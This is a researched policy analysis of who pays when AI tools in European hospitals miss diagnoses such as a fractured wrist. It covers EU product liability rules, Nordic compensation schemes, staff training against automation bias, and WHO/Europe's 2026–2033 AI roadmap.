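Under the new directive, the woman still has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She can ask the court to order the firm to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the firm to present the evidence in an understandable form.

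The court must presume that the program was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The firm fails to disclose the evidence.
- She shows that the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. In technically difficult cases, if the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link after evidence has been disclosed, she only has to show that it is likely for the court to presume it. The firm being sued can rebut all of these presumptions.

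Under the new law, a patient may be spared having to prove a specific defect in the algorithm, but only after meeting one of the conditions. *Legal and ethical reflections* therefore overstates the law's effect by describing it as removing the need for that proof.

### Is one missed fracture a defect?

Missing one fracture is weak evidence that the program is defective, because its maker promised only that it finds 92% of them. The miss probably isn't an "obvious malfunction" either, unless anyone could have seen the break. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to prevent it, so the woman could argue that a fracture reader's purpose is to prevent missed fractures. The firm would answer that it never promised to find every fracture.

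Disclosure could help her more. If the hospital's records show 200 confirmed fractures, the program should have missed about 16 at the stated rate. Twenty misses could easily be bad luck, but 40 would be very strong evidence that it was performing below its specification. An ordinary patient can't get these numbers on her own, and they may not exist if the hospital never compared the program's results with later diagnoses.

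Proving a defect might not prove that it caused her injury. If the program misses 20% of fractures instead of the promised 8%, 12 of every 20 misses are extra, and hers was probably one of them. If it misses 12%, only four of every 12 are extra, and the firm could argue that a program working as promised would probably have missed her fracture too. The presumption about typical injuries should help her, but the firm could use this calculation to try to rebut it.

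In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that if pacemakers from one series have a potential defect, a court can treat every pacemaker in the series as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. The same reasoning might help patients harmed by the fracture reader, because every copy of a program is the same. But a program with a published error rate poses a different kind of risk from a pacemaker that may stop without warning.

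In most countries, the firm can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It can't blame a defect on a later software update that it controlled, and it is also liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety. The doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the firm owes the woman, though the firm may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

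An injured patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the firm responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a program's automatic logs for only six months, so the record of what the program showed the doctor could be deleted long before her time to sue runs out.

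A hospital that builds its own fracture reader may count as the maker. The directive includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, but only if they put it into service "in the course of a commercial activity". A public hospital's emergency department may not meet that condition.

### Compensation without blame

Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Iceland have patient compensation schemes in which an insurer or public body decides most claims without a trial. Their common name, "no-fault schemes", is slightly misleading because a bad result alone doesn't entitle a patient to money.

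In Sweden the woman would file a claim with the health provider's insurer. For a missed diagnosis, the assessors ask whether an experienced specialist would have recognised the fracture from the information available at the time. If so, the scheme compensates her without deciding whether the doctor was negligent. The scheme separately covers injuries from faulty medical equipment, so a defective program could qualify too. Her claim would probably fail if even an experienced specialist could not have seen the fracture and the program wasn't defective.

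These schemes suit AI errors because the patient doesn't have to show whether the doctor or the program made the mistake. They do less to make anyone careful, unless the insurer tries to recover money from the program's maker or uses the claims to find dangerous products.

### If the doctor overrules a correct alert

If the program marked the fracture and the doctor dismissed the mark, the woman's negligence claim is stronger, because the record shows that the program pointed the doctor to the right spot. She still wouldn't automatically win, because many alerts can be false. If 100 of 1,000 patients have fractures, and the program finds 92% of them but also marks 10% of healthy patients, it produces 92 correct alerts and 90 false ones. A doctor using it would be right to dismiss almost half of its alerts, so a court would have to ask whether a competent doctor would have dismissed this one.

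She has little claim left against the maker, because the program worked. She might still argue that so many false alerts made the correct ones useless, but that case would be hard to win.

| Route | What she must prove if the program missed the fracture | Where that claim could fail | If the doctor overruled a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Care below a competent doctor's, and that it caused the harm | The break was hard to see, or would not have healed anyway | Stronger, but false alerts are common |
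| Hospital | The doctor's negligence, or poor testing, staffing or training | No clear duty to test locally; missing records | Still liable for its doctor |
| Maker | A defect that caused the harm, with help from presumptions | The program performed as promised | Very weak |
| Swedish scheme | An experienced specialist would have seen the break | No specialist would have seen it | Much the same |

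A doctor who knows that the program records every overruled alert may accept more alerts, or order a CT scan whenever the program disagrees. This protects the doctor but doesn't always protect the patient or the hospital's budget.

Judges will have to decide how to weigh such records in real cases, perhaps including the first English claims that name AI. The new directive should make rulings easier to track. It requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the European Commission to collect them in a public database, though confidential settlements won't appear there.

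### Chatbots

The directive also covers commercial software that is free to use, so it is relevant to the general chatbots that medical device law mostly leaves out. A firm might argue that its chatbot only supplied information. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. It rejected a claim over an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

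A chatbot differs from a printed column because it questions the patient and composes an answer, but it is uncertain how far courts will accept that distinction. Courts can reduce compensation if the patient was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning to call an ambulance.

### How far countries have got

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many are likely to miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer count by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Five had made no known public progress: Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Spain and Portugal, where Kluge had called for liability standards weeks before.

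Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first full revision of German product liability since 1989. Austria published a draft in late October, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article by a software developer (Januschewsky, 2026).

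A delay could hurt patients, because they generally can't base a claim against a private firm directly on a directive. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but Austria's 1988 law defines a product as a physical object, which leaves them little room to do so.

Countries are also adopting different versions of the directive. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) that Finland's draft omits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany, Sweden and several others keep it. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

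Compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law. For a retired patient with a stiff wrist and no lost earnings, this compensation could be most of the claim.

The directive mostly does not affect the 26 countries outside the EU, although Northern Ireland also has to adopt it, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a clearer claim against the maker of a new AI fracture-detection tool than a patient in Liverpool.

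### The directive the EU dropped

The EU had planned a second law for claims based on fault. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, who would have to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. The Commission's September 2022 proposal was milder, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault led to the AI's output.

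National governments showed little interest in the proposed AI Liability Directive. Diplomats questioned the need for it once the EU had decided to include software in the Product Liability Directive, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (work programme, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*).

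Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposed AI liability directive through Parliament, called the plan to withdraw it a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, Euronews, 2025). Parliament's consumer protection committee voted to keep working on the proposal, though Andreas Schwab, another German member, wanted more time first, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, defended the withdrawal by saying that countries would have applied the directive "in different ways" (Euronews, 2025).

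Her reason is weak because countries already apply different fault rules without it. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* cites the withdrawal as evidence that the EU still has no harmonised fault-based liability for AI. National law therefore still governs claims against doctors and hospitals.

Withdrawing the 2022 proposal probably left the woman with the broken wrist no worse off, because its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The fracture reader and most other AI-assisted diagnostics in use today work this way. The withdrawal matters more for systems that act without a doctor's decision, such as a chatbot that sends patients home.

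### Deterring useful tools or failing patients

Unclear liability could deter hospitals from using good tools. Insurers may charge more for a risk, or refuse to cover it, when they can't tell who will pay. Doctors who expect blame whether they follow the program or overrule it have good reason not to use it. Some hospitals have put off using AI to get legal advice, which suggests that this effect is real, but its size is unclear.

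Unclear liability could also leave patients without compensation. A specialist can examine the woman's X-ray fairly cheaply, but a machine learning expert might cost more than her wrist claim is worth. If the doctor blames the program and the firm blames the doctor, she may have to pay for both experts or drop the claim.

Clear rules would solve only the first of these two problems, although people often use both arguments together to call for them. A law could be clear and still leave patients to bear every loss. Strict liability for makers would compensate more patients, but it could drive some small firms out of the market. It could also make hospitals more willing to buy from the remaining firms, which would share the cost of compensation. *AI product liability under EU and Canadian laws* reports that academics disagree about whether negligence or strict liability is better for AI.

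A country that wants a liability standard could start with the uncertainties in the fracture case. It could state when a doctor may rely on a normal result, require hospitals to keep the program's logs for as long as patients can sue, and make the hospital pay first and then recover the money from the maker. The last rule would help patients most, because they could get compensation while the hospital and the maker argued about the algorithm.

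## What national strategies, training and the 2026 roadmap can change

A government can make hospitals keep a program's logs for longer without a national AI strategy, but it needs a law and an official with the time to draft one. In Lisbon, though, Kluge asked for a strategy and staff training in every country that uses AI in health care, and in October 2026 the region's 53 governments unanimously adopted a roadmap that covers both. The strategies, training and roadmap can help patients only indirectly, once a ministry pays for something, a hospital changes how it works, or a doctor looks at an X-ray differently.

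### What a strategy needs to contain

If a health ministry promises in its strategy only to promote the safe and ethical use of AI in diagnosis, a hospital that uses AI to detect fractures can carry on as before. Another ministry might commit to having every hospital with such a program compare a sample of its results with patients' later diagnoses by the end of 2028. The ministry would pay for the staff time, and the device regulator would publish the figures. The second strategy would affect what hospitals do, but both would count as AI strategies for health in WHO/Europe's survey.

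Four countries have such a strategy and seven are preparing one, according to Novillo Ortiz's slides and UN News (2025), but neither source names them. WHO/Europe has produced country profiles from the survey, including ones for Albania and Serbia, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *Artificial Intelligence for Health in the WHO European Region*. These profiles are the obvious place to start a comparison.

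Norway has a plan of this kind, whether or not it is one of the four. Its health directorate published a joint AI plan for the health and care services for 2024 and 2025. Much of it dealt with practical obstacles. For example, it had several agencies work together to advise hospitals and municipalities on which laws apply to a tool. Such advice could help, because some hospitals in the European Commission's study had put off using AI while they looked for legal advice. A ministry could measure whether the service works by tracking how many hospitals use it and how much sooner they reach a decision.

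### Whether countries with a strategy do better

The survey can't settle this, because it collected governments' answers about rules and tools, not data on missed diagnoses. Even with good patient data, four countries would be a very small sample. If strategies made no difference and someone ranked the 50 countries by how safely their hospitals used AI, all four countries with a strategy would still land in the top half by luck about one time in 18. Even that result would therefore be fairly weak evidence. Rich countries with well-run ministries are probably also more likely both to write a strategy and to have careful hospitals, so a strategy could look effective even if it changed nothing.

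The seven countries that were preparing strategies offer a better test. They will finish at different times, so WHO/Europe could track one measure, such as the share of hospitals that check their AI tools on local patients, before and after each strategy takes effect. It could then compare the change with the change over the same years in countries that wrote no strategy. The comparison needs figures from before the strategies take effect, but some of the seven countries may have finished theirs since the survey closed.

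### Estonia, Finland, Spain and England

In November 2025 WHO/Europe cited three countries as examples of governments taking the initiative. Estonia has a single platform that combines health records with insurance and population data, and AI tools can draw on it. Finland has put money into teaching health staff about AI, while Spain is testing AI in primary care to catch diseases early. A country could do any of these without a health-specific strategy, and WHO/Europe gave no results for patients.

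Estonia's platform may be the most useful of the three for safety. Linked records make it possible to find every patient whom a hospital sent home after a "normal" X-ray and another clinic later diagnosed with a fracture. According to Novillo Ortiz, 33 of the 50 countries have a health data hub, and in 25 of them the hub includes emergency care data. Those 25 countries already have some of the data for such a check, but they would also need data from other clinics, permission to link the visits, and a record of which X-rays the program had read.

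England has better evidence on what central direction and money can achieve. In 2023 the NHS put £21 million into AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 hospital trusts. Researchers led by University College London found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after contracting was due to finish, 23 of the 66 trusts were not using the tools in patient care. Busy staff had little time for the project, old IT systems were hard to connect, and some clinicians were sceptical. Dedicated project managers and national support helped.

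The evaluation covered one programme and looked at how hospitals bought and installed the tools, not whether patients did better. But a third of the hospitals weren't using the tools even though they had money, a deadline and a list of things to buy. A strategy that offers none of these would probably have achieved less.

A short law can sometimes achieve more than a long national strategy. The EU's AI Act doesn't require hospitals to tell patients when AI is used to read their X-rays, but France's 2021 bioethics law requires health professionals to make sure patients know about any machine-learning tools used in their care. French doctors may not always comply, but patients can cite the law if they don't.

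### What AI courses for health staff cover

At least 28 of the 50 countries in the survey do not teach health professionals about AI, either before they qualify or at work. Novillo Ortiz counts 12 countries that offer training at work to doctors, eight to nurses, five to medical technicians and two to community health workers. The low figure for technicians is worrying if the category includes the people who position patients and take the images, because even a good AI program can perform poorly on a badly taken image.

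These counts don't distinguish a one-hour webinar from a course with an exam. A course's content matters at least as much as its length. A general course covers how a program learns from examples, why biased data leads to biased results, and what the law requires of staff. But a doctor needs training on the particular product to learn, for example, that the ward's fracture-detection software tends to miss breaks in elderly patients.

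Two 2022 reports by Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab, then the health service's AI programme, recommended general education for the whole workforce and specific training for each product's users. The aim was "appropriate confidence", meaning clinicians should rely on a program as much as the evidence for it justifies in each case. This is a better aim than raising trust in AI, which would worsen automation bias whenever the program is wrong.

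Training is also expensive, mainly because of the time it takes. If a country gave each of its 50,000 doctors a 20-hour course, that would take a million hours, roughly what 600 doctors work in a year. The training could be well worth it, but a ministry should know what it gets in return, particularly if the country is already short of doctors.

Teaching students is cheaper but slow. Someone who starts a six-year medical degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2032 and then need several more years to become a radiologist. The roadmap ends in 2033, so almost all the specialists who read X-rays while it runs will have left medical school before they could be taught any new curriculum.

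### Whether training reduces misplaced trust

Some of the most direct evidence comes from aviation research. In an experiment Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Some of the students first learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. They were less likely than the others to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but just as likely to overlook a problem when the aid failed to point it out.

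If the same holds in hospitals, a course might help a doctor dismiss a mark on a healthy bone but do little to help them spot a break that the program left unmarked. Missing a break is more dangerous for an emergency patient, who goes home without treatment. But students in a simulator differ greatly from experienced doctors, and a hospital course could be much better than the experiment's short briefing.

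Letting trainees see a program make mistakes may work better than warning them that it can. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, engineering students ran a simulated control room with a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw the program make mistakes during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards.

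A more recent trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians then worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received only sound advice, while the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% on diagnosis and the second about 73%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the bad advice lowered scores on each of those cases by roughly 23 points.

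Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from the AI's errors. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained doctors might have lost 40 points or only 20. The physicians were also working on written cases under time pressure, and the AI advice they saw contained far more errors than a decent program would make.

A ministry could get a clearer answer fairly cheaply. Most training programmes reach hospitals in stages anyway, so it could choose at random which hospitals go first. It could then give doctors at all of them the same X-rays, some with wrong AI results, and compare how many errors the trained and untrained doctors catch. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the effect lasts.

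Hospitals could also make such tests part of routine work. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and see what they miss. A hospital could add old X-rays with known fractures that the program left unmarked to a doctor's workload, as long as staff agreed and nobody mistook the test for a real patient. The hospital could then measure the results of training rather than rely on a certificate. The tests would take time on busy night shifts, so the hospital would need to keep the number of images small.

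### What the 53 countries adopted

Health ministers and senior officials adopted the AI roadmap at the annual session of WHO/Europe's Regional Committee, held in Copenhagen from 27 to 29 October 2026. The roadmap runs from 2026 to 2033, and ICT&health described it as the region's first joint approach to AI in health care. It is voluntary, like everything the committee adopts.

Novillo Ortiz presented the roadmap's vision and four strategic areas before the vote. The vision describes AI as "safely integrated into health systems" across the region, improving care and making the systems more resilient and sustainable. It also mentions citizens' choices, strong ethical and legal standards, a capable workforce and trusted data. The vision is written as if health systems will integrate AI, whereas participants in WHO/Europe's online Knowledge Community had said the year before that health systems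 should sometimes delay or reject a tool.

For each strategic area, the table gives one of the survey's counts and an example of a result patients might notice. The examples are illustrations and don't come from the roadmap.

| Strategic area | Position in the 2024–25 survey | A result that would matter to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategic leadership | 5 of 41 countries had set up a new agency to oversee AI | Regulators restrict tools that perform badly |
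| Ethical, regulatory and legal frameworks | 13 of 50 had requirements for validating AI products | Hospitals test tools on their own patients first |
| Data and digital infrastructure | 33 of 50 had a health data hub | Analysts can trace patients who received a wrong all-clear |
| Capacity-building, implementation and learning | 8 of 50 trained nurses in AI at work | Staff catch more of a program's errors |

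(The 41 in the first row are apparently the countries that had a general AI strategy or were developing one. A country that gave the job to an existing agency wouldn't count among the five, but may well have made the better choice.)

The largest gap in the second area is in generative AI, which includes chatbots and other programs that generate text. Only three countries had legal requirements for it in the health sector when they answered the survey.

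The slides attach no targets, reporting dates or money to the four areas. The roadmap's usefulness depends largely on whether governments have added these, and on which targets they choose. If WHO/Europe counts strategies, for example, the roadmap could look like a success without having changed anything. The total would rise from four to 11 if the seven countries already preparing a strategy finished it. The number of countries with an agency monitoring AI in health care could also rise from 12 to 25 by 2033 through work that began before the roadmap existed.

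Counting documents also rewards haste. A ministry can publish a strategy in a few months to meet a target, whereas getting hospitals to report their AI tools' errors might take years and produce embarrassing numbers. A target for error reporting would be harder to agree on but much more useful.

### What countries said in Copenhagen

Public remarks on AI by two small countries suggest that the agreement was broad. Luxembourg argued that innovation is not an end in itself and that AI tools must meet the needs of patients and professionals and have demonstrated their usefulness, safety and impact, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls for Stronger International Cooperation at WHO Europe Meeting* (2026). Taken literally, that is a demanding standard, because few AI tools have shown an impact on patients in a proper trial.

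Brodie (2026), in *Monaco calls for stronger European health cooperation at WHO meeting in Copenhagen*, reports that Monaco asked for ethical principles to guide the development of AI so that it supports medical professionals and improves care. Hardly anybody would disagree with that, which helps explain how 53 governments, including Russia and Ukraine, adopted the roadmap unanimously. They would have been more divided over who should pay for missed fractures.

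Luxembourg also wanted less fragmentation in global health, without new coordination or reporting mechanisms. It was talking about international health organisations in general, and reporting is a burden for small ministries. But a voluntary roadmap can't fine anyone, so it relies mainly on governments reporting what they have done and not wanting to lag behind other countries.

Apart from reporting, the roadmap could help officials seek funding, because they can point out to the finance ministry that their country's own minister voted for it. Shared templates could also save a small country from writing a procurement guide or a training course from scratch. Both effects are plausible, and probably larger in countries that have done little so far than in those with their own experts.

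### The bodies behind the roadmap

WHO/Europe can draw on two groups. The first is the Technical Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, whose ten members began work in September 2025. According to WHO/Europe (2025), they advise the regional director on ethics, regulation and training, and on monitoring and evaluating AI in health settings. They include a philosopher, a health lawyer, computer scientists, and officials or advisers from the French and Finnish health ministries. Six of the ten work in EU countries, two in the United States, one in Britain and one in Uzbekistan.

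The group has useful expertise but not much time. It is required to meet only once a year, though it can add meetings, and its first two-year term ends in autumn 2027, six years before the roadmap does. Evaluation is one of its tasks, so it could reasonably start by recommending a few measures that every country can collect.

The second body is a working group of member states. In November 2025, WHO/Europe sent all 53 governments a letter, *Establishing a Member State working group on digital health and artificial intelligence*, asking each to nominate a technical expert and a policy expert. It suggested choosing them from health ministries, public health institutes and national digitalisation offices. The group meets online in English and Russian. WHO/Europe also planned to invite the European Commission, the OECD and UN agencies to join the effort.

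The letter asked the group to help make AI a working part of WHO/Europe's programme for 2026–2030, update an older digital health plan and contribute to a new global strategy. The timetable set aside February to May 2026 for comments on drafts, June for formal consultation and October for submission to the Regional Committee. The letter didn't name the AI roadmap, but if the roadmap followed the same timetable, governments had already seen a draft when Kluge issued his warning in July.

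Nearly all of the suggested members work in or near government. That makes sense for drafting a document that governments have to accept, but they may know little about what happens in an emergency department at night. The survey had the same weakness. Countries could add this clinical knowledge by nominating a radiologist or a hospital safety officer as their technical expert, since the letter allows for "comparable institutions".

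### Money and staff

WHO/Europe is shrinking as it takes on the roadmap. Kluge told governments that the office's reorganisation meant delivering "differently with less". WHO cited "unprecedented budgetary pressures" in its account of its results in the region for 2024 and 2025. In Copenhagen, Luxembourg drew attention to the effects of staff cuts and asked for manageable workloads. At the same session, the countries approved a strategy for healthy ageing, which also needs staff.

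Partners may fill some of the gap. In June 2026 WHO/Europe signed an agreement on digital health and AI with Healthcare Denmark (WHO/Europe, *No country should have to build its digital health future alone*, 2026). Other countries could use Denmark's extensive experience with digital health records. But Healthcare Denmark is a public-private partnership that promotes Danish health care solutions abroad, so a ministry that takes its advice should also get independent advice before buying any of them.

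The cuts will probably hurt most outside the EU. EU countries can rely on the Commission, the AI Office and shared notified bodies, and the Commission helped pay for WHO/Europe's report on them. Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan have none of this. A WHO adviser who can spend a month at the ministry might help them more than the roadmap.

### How an earlier plan fared

In September 2022 the Regional Committee adopted a similar plan, the digital health action plan for 2023–2030, partly to strengthen countries' ability to govern digital technology. WHO/Europe notes that countries agreed to an update every two years and to revise the plan's list of "illustrative actions" as necessary. These actions are examples of what a country might do, so countries are not obliged to carry them out.

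WHO/Europe's *Leveraging data, artificial intelligence and digital health in the WHO European Region* (2026) summarises the office's 2025 support as missions, workshops, briefings and technical guidance. This support may well have been useful, but judging it would require knowing what ministries did differently afterwards.

Governments can easily produce digital health strategies without deciding how to tell whether the technology works. WHO/Europe's survey of digital health in 2022 found that 44 of the 53 countries had a national strategy but only 19 had guidance on how to evaluate digital health tools, so at least 25 had a strategy without such guidance. The plan had barely begun by then, so it can't be blamed for the gap.

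Nor do the low figures in the later AI survey prove that the plan failed. It covered everything from telemedicine to health records, and the countries might have done even less on AI without it. What the region lacks is a clean comparison over time, and the number of overlapping plans will make one harder to get:

| Plan | Period | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Regional digital health action plan | 2023–2030 | September 2022 |
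| European Programme of Work, which includes AI | 2026–2030 | October 2025 |
| Regional AI roadmap | 2026–2033 | October 2026 |
| Global strategy on digital health | 2028–2033 | Draft due before the World Health Assembly in 2027 |

If a country starts training its nurses in 2029, any of the four plans could be the reason. WHO/Europe could at least find out whether the training happened by repeating the AI survey every two years with the same questions. It already has the questionnaire, a contact in each of the 50 countries that answered, and results to compare against. It would only need to add a question about how often hospitals check their AI tools for accuracy.
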